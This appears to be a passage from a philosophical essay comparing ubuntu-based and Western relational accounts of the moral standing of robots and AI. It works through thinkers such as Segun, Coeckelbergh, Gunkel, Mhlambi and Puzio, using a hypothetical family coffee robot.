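Segun also criticizes the companies behind AI in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024). He argues that their pursuit of profit threatens communal relationships and human dignity, both central to sub-Saharan African ethics.

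Segun points out that communal life is supposed to benefit everyone, yet technology companies pay workers in poorer countries very little to label data. He thinks social media recommendation systems keep users absorbed in themselves until they are addicted and detached from the people around them. Systems built for one society can also damage another. During Nigeria's October 2020 protests against police abuses, Facebook's automated moderation removed genuine images as disinformation. Segun traces this to tools Facebook had developed after the 2016 American election.

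Segun, like Metz, bases dignity largely on the capacity to commune with others. A company that collects people's data to sell them things treats them as a means to profit and ignores this capacity. Segun also criticizes COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It cannot assess whether someone is able to relate well to others, and by relying on the past it leaves too little room for forgiveness and reconciliation. This is a good objection if personhood is something people achieve and can lose and regain.

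His evidence that AI isolates people is weaker. He cites research that found depression was three times as common among young adults on social media, but depression might also lead people to spend more time online. Many of his other examples are of companies behaving badly, so they don't show that the technology would be harmful if companies used it responsibly.

If profit is the problem, a Harmony built by a charity would be no cause for worry. Friedman's argument would still apply to the charity's robot if Chuck stopped seeing his friends. The trial by Zhao and colleagues supports her on this point, because an assistant that answers a recipe question can replace a call to a relative whether or not anyone profits from it.

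### Harmony's standing and Chuck's growth

Friedman's main claim is compatible with Jecker and Atuire's, though they seem to draw opposite lessons from ubuntu. Jecker and Atuire ask what a robot must be like to have high moral standing, while Friedman asks what a human needs to become good. A newborn matters as much as anyone, but a father who spoke to nobody except his baby for ten years would fail to do much of what ubuntu requires of him. The robot Kaspar probably has no moral standing, but it may still help a child make friends.

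They do disagree about whether a robot can be kind or loyal, but Friedman's claims concern the machines of 2022, not robots like Klara. If Klara existed, Friedman would have to decide whether Klara's friendship with Josie was a humane relationship. Friedman's only grounds for saying it was not would be that Klara is not human or that Josie's family bought her.

Segun holds both kinds of view in a single article. Although he fears what AI does to communities, he thinks care robots, robot nannies and possibly sex robots could enter the moral circle, because people identify with them and show them solidarity. He doesn't think consciousness matters here. His view is more inclusive than Metz's theory, which requires a quality of life. On Segun's view, Harmony might deserve moral consideration even if the company that sold it was damaging the community.

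The two positions can still give Chuck conflicting reasons. If a robot gains standing through close relationships with human beings, his years with Harmony strengthen its claim on him, but they also hold back his own growth if they keep him away from other people. Suppose he takes Friedman's advice and starts going out again. He can sell Harmony if it has gained no standing, but if it has, he may owe it something better than being sold or stored away, and he would have to work out how to provide that without returning to his old way of living.

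## The ubuntu robot and the Western relational approach

Harmony is a companion for one man, whereas Coeckelbergh (2022), in *The Ubuntu Robot*, asks what a robot would be like if its makers thought first about a community. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna, and the American philosopher David Gunkel lead the relational turn in Western robot ethics. Coeckelbergh recognises that a Western author who borrows from African thought may romanticise it, but he thinks that avoiding this risk altogether would make dialogue between cultures impossible.

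### A robot that learns the local customs

Coeckelbergh starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's account of language. Wittgenstein argued that a word's meaning depends on how people use it in activities such as giving orders, rather than on an object it stands for. He called these activities "language-games" and saw them as part of a whole way of living, a "form of life".

Coeckelbergh thinks machines get their meaning in the same way. His example is a robot that serves coffee. Each culture has its own rules for serving coffee, perhaps about whom to serve first or how often to offer more. If the robot breaks them, people will think it doesn't work, even if the coffee is good. But a robot can also change the rules. A family may come to prefer the robot's way of serving, and a robot that conducted weddings would probably alter the ceremony a little.

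Coeckelbergh argues that designers in the West build robots for individuals, such as companions for lonely people in cities. An ubuntu robot would put the family or the community first. It would learn the group's customs as a child does, have a social role and take its goals from the group. It would help an old woman because she belongs to the group, not because of her wishes as an individual. Coeckelbergh doubts that companion robots would catch on where people still find company in one another. A robot that sent its owner out to see the neighbours would address much of Friedman's worry that robots will crowd out human company.

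The ubuntu robot might have the same hardware as a Western one. According to Coeckelbergh, the difference lies mainly in how people use, program and teach it. This follows from his view of meaning, but it gives an engineer little guidance, especially when members of the group disagree. For example, a family might tell the robot to keep the front door locked because the grandmother sometimes gets lost, but she wants to go for a walk. If the robot takes its goals from the group, it will keep her inside. A robot built on Gyekye's moderate communitarianism, which protects individual rights, might open the door and go with her. Coeckelbergh does not say which of these would be the ubuntu robot.

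Coeckelbergh thinks the West needs ubuntu robots more than Africa does, because they could make people in individualistic societies reflect on how they live. He suggests developing the idea as an art project and wants people from ubuntu cultures to have a say in it. He accepts that many Africans in cities already live partly by individualistic customs. *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa* (Naidoo, 2026) considers what happens to relational personhood when people deal every day with chatbots that simulate social life without sharing in it. If such chatbots become popular in South Africa, Coeckelbergh's doubt about companion robots will apply to fewer places than he hoped.

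Coeckelbergh calls the ubuntu robot "a member of the group", at least insofar as it is social, but he does not discuss whether the group owes it anything. Membership might be only a job, in which case the family could scrap the robot once someone else took over making the coffee. His views on moral standing come from his work with Gunkel.

### Treatment before properties

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, describe the property-based view as an argument in three steps. Philosophers choose a property that is enough for moral standing, such as sentience, check whether a being has it, and then conclude whether the being has moral standing. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object that it is hard to justify the choice of property and hard to tell whether another being has it.

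They claim that people first meet a being and treat it as someone or as something, and only afterwards find the properties that seem to justify this treatment. On this view, a being's moral standing therefore depends on its relation to us and on how we respond to it.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reach this view by different routes. Gunkel builds on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that another person makes an ethical demand on us before we know anything about them. Gunkel extends this idea to animals and machines. Coeckelbergh emphasises language. In his view, calling an AI system "just a machine" describes it and also helps determine how others will treat it.

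This is plausible as psychology. Many owners name a robot vacuum cleaner as soon as they bring it home, and presumably few first ask whether it is conscious. But explaining how people come to treat something a certain way does not show whether they are right to. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, grants that Gunkel is probably right about the order but still thinks that mental properties help determine which treatment is appropriate.

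Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties, which still matter in the way they appear to people within a relationship. They add, following Kant, that we have no access to what a thing is in itself. This is a fair answer to critics such as Henrik Skaug Sætra, who calls their approach a camouflaged property-based view, but it does not answer Nyholm. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed babies felt little pain. Nobody has direct access to a baby's experience, but evidence of how babies' bodies reacted gave surgeons a good reason to change, and they had owed the babies pain relief all along.

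It is also unclear how a relationship produces moral standing. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that moral status is "decided and conferred", which suggests that people create it. They also write that we are "called upon and obligated" before we know what something is, which suggests that people can fail to respond as they should. The difference matters in their own example of industrial farming. If people confer standing, pigs are only raw material on a farm where everybody treats them that way. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh criticise such farms, so they must think that the people there are getting something wrong. But then they need to explain why a farmer is obligated to a pig and not to a sack of feed, and the obvious explanation is that the pig can suffer.

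Several critics accuse the approach of relativism. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that standards can differ between cultures without everything being permissible, because people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. Coeckelbergh adds that a being's status becomes a social fact, which no individual can change at will. This addresses the worry about individual whims, but it is less help when a whole society is mistaken, since the low status of farm pigs is also a stable social fact.

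### One household robot

Suppose the coffee robot has spent six years with a family. It serves visitors, takes the grandmother to the clinic and reminds her grandson to ring his aunt. The grandmother is fond of it, the grandson regards it as an appliance, and nobody knows whether it feels anything. The table compares what Metz's modal relationism, the 2022 account by Jecker and colleagues, and the approach of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh imply about this robot.

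| Question | Metz | Jecker and colleagues | Gunkel and Coeckelbergh |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the robot need for high standing? | The capacity to care about people, and a life that can go well or badly | To commune with people and treat them well | Nothing in particular, since its standing arises from how people meet it and respond |
| Does standing come in degrees? | Yes, depending on capacities | Yes, depending largely on conduct | They propose no scale |
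| Can the robot lose it? | Only if its nature, or human nature, changed | Probably, through bad conduct | Yes, as relationships and customs change |
| Whose relationships count? | Possible ones with typical human beings | Actual ones with human beings | Actual ones with the people who meet it |
| Who decides? | Nobody, since it is a matter of fact | The human community, which can misjudge | The people who respond to it, within the limits of their language and culture |
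| Do humans come first? | Not before a robot with full standing | Yes, other things being equal | They give no general priority |
| Does the theory rest on a capacity? | Yes | Partly, since the robot must also use it | No |

In the family's disagreement, Metz would say that either the grandmother or the grandson is mistaken about the robot, though it may be hard to find out which. Jecker and colleagues would look at how the robot has behaved towards the household. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would hold the grandmother and the grandson each responsible for their own response. But if people confer standing, the robot seems to have it when the grandmother is in the room but not when the grandson is.

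Coeckelbergh could avoid this result by appealing to the shared language and customs that limit what individuals can do. But most societies treat robots as property, so their customs would support the grandson. His approach, which in principle opens moral standing to almost anything, might then protect this robot less than an ubuntu account would, on which its six years of kindness count even if the wider society does not yet accept that they do.

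The Western relational approach is more generous if the robot behaves badly. If the robot started repeating gossip and setting relatives against one another, Jecker and colleagues would have reason to deny that it is a person, as they did with Adam. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not make moral standing depend on conduct, which is an advantage because an unpleasant being can still be wronged.

Whether humans come first would matter in a house fire if a neighbour who had never met the grandmother or the robot could carry out only one of them. Jecker and colleagues would tell the neighbour to save the grandmother. Metz's theory implies the same unless the robot has full standing, which is doubtful while nobody knows whether its life can go well or badly. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that humans "need not be the moral reference point", and they don't rank the grandmother and the robot. They could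 say that the grandmother's cries give the neighbour a stronger reason to help. But if the robot can cry out just as loudly, the reason for saving her must be something about her, such as her pain.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh may also have kept humans at the centre more than they intend. They say we experience other beings "in relationship to us", and in practice "us" means human beings. Sætra makes this criticism in the title of his paper, which calls the relational approach "neo-anthropocentric". Jecker and colleagues also measure robots by their relationships with humans, but they say so openly and try to defend this standard.

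### A capacity for relationships is still a capacity

Metz's theory is relational, but in one respect it is closer to property-based views than to Gunkel's. It fits the three-step argument that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject almost exactly. The relevant property is the capacity to commune with typical human beings. For Metz, we find out whether a robot has this capacity, and therefore how much it matters, before we decide how to treat it, whereas Gunkel puts the treatment first.

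According to Metz, an identical robot that has never left its box in a warehouse would have the same standing as the family's robot, because it could form the same relationships. On Gunkel's view, it would have no standing yet, because nobody has met it. Jecker and colleagues would probably also deny it standing, because it has not been kind to anybody.

Metz also faces the problem of knowing what goes on inside another being. Wareham had to argue at length that a machine that appears to care about people really does. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would say they wanted to avoid searching for such inner states, but to do so they give up the question of whether the robot cares, which the grandmother might very much want answered.

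Metz's view still differs from one that relies on sentience, because whether a robot can be an object of community depends partly on what people are able to care about, while whether it can feel pain depends only on the robot. If people changed so that they could no longer care for machines, the robot would lose its standing as an object of community even though it had not changed.

The theories therefore do not divide simply into African and Western ones. Wareham classed Coeckelbergh's early work on robots, and one of Wareham's own earlier articles, as relying on Western conceptions of personhood. Yet Jecker and colleagues are closer to Coeckelbergh than to Metz on whether a relationship must actually exist.

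### Relationality in place of rationality

Mhlambi (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, wants to change the criterion for personhood. In his account, Western thought has long treated rationality as the essence of personhood, while racism and sexism kept many people from being seen as fully rational and therefore from having full status. Mhlambi argues that AI inherited this ideal and its inequalities. People who regard a machine as rational may miss that it is copying discriminatory patterns in its data. In a talk announced on the University of Toronto's *Ethics of AI in Context Emerging Scholars* page, he traces the ideal from the logic machines of the medieval philosopher Ramon Lull to Alan Turing's "thinking machines" and modern AI.

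This history is a good reason to be suspicious when powerful people decide who counts as rational. It does not show that rationality is the wrong standard, because the people they excluded were as rational as anyone, and a defender can say that the powerful applied the standard dishonestly. Mhlambi has a stronger case if rationality leaves out something important even when people apply it fairly. Ubuntu suggests that it does, since a brilliant man who cares about nobody is a poor example of what a person should be.

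Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains how someone can lose personhood in Mhlambi's framework, which ties personhood to service to the community. Ubuntu rests on social progress, social harmony and human dignity, and an offence against any of them can make someone *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person". A human offender is still biologically human, so this resembles the loss of achieved personhood, and a machine could fail in the same way.

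Mhlambi's standard gives a different answer about the family's robot if it secretly sends recordings of the household to its manufacturer. According to Wright, Mhlambi thinks AI systems lose any claim to personhood when surveillance takes away people's privacy and dignity. The grandmother's relationship with the robot seems as warm as before, so nothing in her experience of it would lower its standing on Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's approach, at least until she finds out. Mhlambi's standard seems better here than judging the robot only by how it appears to the people who love it.

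However, the robot may be unable to refuse to send the recordings, or may not know that it is sending them. The fault would then be the manufacturer's, and it would be odd to judge the robot's character by that. If a robot with so little control over its conduct was never a candidate for personhood, its years of apparent kindness shouldn't have counted in its favor either.

Mhlambi's ubuntu includes ties to nature and the ancestors, and Dyer (2025), in *Ubuntu and the More-Than-Human*, adds ties to the unborn. These ties make ubuntu less human-centred than the Zulu saying suggests. They do not obviously strengthen the case for robots' moral standing, since robots are not living things or anyone's descendants. They may mainly make robots accountable for more, since a robot could serve one household well and still damage a nearby river or harm people not yet born.

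### Shared abilities and lasting ties

Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, thinks Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not go far enough. She calls theirs an "as-if properties approach" because people still respond to a robot as if it had human properties such as intelligence or feelings. She also objects that they treat relationships as connecting individuals who already exist separately. In her "eco-relational" approach, named after the Greek word for a house, humans and non-humans are interconnected from the start.

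Puzio's argument depends on her view that abilities such as intelligence and memory are activities people carry out with their bodies, surroundings and tools, though we tend to think of them as things a person has. When a surgeon operates with a robot, each adjusts to the other and they do something that neither could do alone. Similarly, the grandmother may remember her medicine only because the robot brings it with her morning coffee. On Puzio's view, they remember the medicine together, so it makes little sense to ask first what she can do by herself and then whether the robot can do the same.

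Puzio compares this to the African idea of a "web of life", which connects all beings, including rivers. The comparison shows a difference between the relational turn and ubuntu that is missing from the table. Gunkel describes how someone who is already a moral agent should respond to another being, while ubuntu is mainly about how someone becomes a person. In ubuntu, the person responding is also a product of relationships. If a child in the family grew up with the robot, the robot would be part of how that child became who they are.

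But it doesn't follow that the robot matters for its own sake. The grandmother also needs her walking stick to get to the clinic, and nobody has duties to the stick. Puzio shows that people depend on non-humans more deeply than robot ethicists usually admit. This is a reason to be careful about what we build and throw away, but not yet a reason to think we can wrong a robot. Puzio concedes that our duties to a being cannot depend only on our subjective relationship with it. She mentions dignity as a concept that protects human lives whatever others feel about them, but does not say what would protect a robot in the same way.

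She may also overestimate how far the African accounts of robots depart from human-centred thinking. She cites the accounts by Wareham and by Jecker and colleagues as examples of a tradition that takes relationships with non-humans seriously from the outset. Both accounts allow a robot to be a person, but the criterion is how it relates to human beings.

Liu and Wang keep the focus on relationships but try to make them easier to measure. They criticize property-based views, relational ethics and ethical behaviourism, which judges a robot by its outward behaviour. Their own standard, relational continuity, is the test of irreplaceability on which Adam would do well. The family could use it to settle their disagreement by checking what would go wrong without the robot, rather than by whose feelings prevail.

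But a robot can be hard to replace for bad reasons. When Sony stopped making spare parts for its robotic dog AIBO and the dogs began to break down, some owners held funerals for them. Puzio rightly treats this as evidence of real affection. But each dog was irreplaceable partly because a company had decided to stop making parts. If the coffee robot's manufacturer prevented the family from moving its memories to another machine, the robot would score higher on Liu and Wang's test without becoming any kinder or more capable of being harmed. If the family could copy everything into a new model, the old robot might suddenly lose its standing.

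Irreplaceability also seems to be the wrong standard for people. A hospital can replace a nurse who has few friends, but she still matters just as much. Liu and Wang propose their standard for social robots, so they need not apply it to her, but they would then need to explain why robots, but not people, must be hard to replace in order to matter.

### Ubuntu as a slogan

Some critics think writers on AI invoke ubuntu without applying it. According to a discussion that the University of Cape Town republished in September 2025, many articles describe a problem with AI, such as bias or the exploitation of data, and then introduce ubuntu as an alternative to Western individualism. They praise care and harmony but don't show how ubuntu would change anyone's decision.

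One can test whether the arguments about robots use "ubuntu" as more than a slogan by removing the word and seeing what is left. Metz's theory stays almost the same, because it rests on his definitions. The 2022 account by Jecker and colleagues also passes in an important respect. Their ubuntu standard leads them to exclude Adam, whom they think a Kantian or a utilitarian would admit, so it clearly affects the verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. Bambale's case doesn't depend on a slogan either, since it relies on particular Hausa words and how people use them.

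The complaint is stronger against advice about design. Jecker and Atuire want designers to start from the needs of communities, and many designers who have never heard of ubuntu would agree. The complaint applies most strongly to Coeckelbergh's ubuntu robot, because it may be the same machine as a Western robot and he does not work through a case in which the family and the grandmother want different things. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh mention ubuntu in only one sentence of their chapter, spelling it "Umbuntu".

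Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, objects more generally that ubuntu has no clear set of principles, that people have used the word for everything from a philosophy to a style of business, and that nobody has explained what "a person is a person through others" would mean for an engineer. Yilma names both Coeckelbergh and Jecker and colleagues here. The objection is fair to Coeckelbergh, who writes about what robots should be like. It matters less to Jecker and colleagues' main claim, because one can decide whether Klara is a person without knowing how to build her.

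Yilma also doubts that ubuntu is a pan-African ethic. Among the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, only Benin's contains anything like it, in a list of values that includes peace and solidarity. This is weak evidence about what Africans believe, because the working group in Mauritius modelled its strategy mainly on Western ones and governments often copy one another's documents. Yilma's claim that the saying became the popular definition of ubuntu only in the early 1990s is better supported. An argument about robots that depends on the saying's exact wording, such as the claim that "other persons" must mean other humans, therefore relies heavily on a recent summary of much older and more varied ideas.

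*Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* similarly warns that bioethics scholars who treat ubuntu as the only African contribution miss other African thinkers, including some who reject any absolute division between human and non-human. Robot ethics has the same gap. A philosopher who began with the thinkers who reject this division might not ask whether a robot can enter a human community, because the question assumes the division.

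Ubuntu does change the analysis in some cases, and the University of Cape Town discussion gives privacy as an example. On a relational view, data about one person is often data about others too, so one person's consent is not enough to share it. The usual view requires only that person's consent. In the case of the coffee robot, the grandmother may have agreed to let it record her, but the neighbours who came for coffee and the aunt on the telephone did not. Some writers go further and propose that communities should govern such data as a shared resource.

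The same discussion describes a feminist critique of ubuntu by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal readings of it may help keep women marginalised. If a family praises the robot for serving visitors without complaint, it is worth asking who used to serve them, and whether anyone praised her or would have let her refuse.

Mensah and van Wynsberghe also look at whom AI harms. The mines that supply its materials and the dumps that receive its electronic waste often displace or harm women in rural Africa who farm and care for relatives. Companies choose these places partly because regulation is weak. Mensah and van Wynsberghe call this a failure of solidarity between regions and generations, and they regard damage to the land as a break in people's ties with their ancestors and descendants. The Cape Town author finds this argument forceful but notes that they say little about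 which institutions would remedy the failure.

Their criticism applies to every account that judges the coffee robot by its relationships. Jecker and colleagues exclude a robot that serves criminals well, because it harms people outside the group. The coffee robot did not choose its battery or where it will be dumped, so it is not to blame in the way the criminals' robot might be. But a philosopher who counts the grandmother's affection for the robot and leaves out the woman whose field lies next to the mine defines the community very narrowly. That woman has a moral claim to be considered when the family asks whether it may throw the robot away, even if the robot has no such claim.
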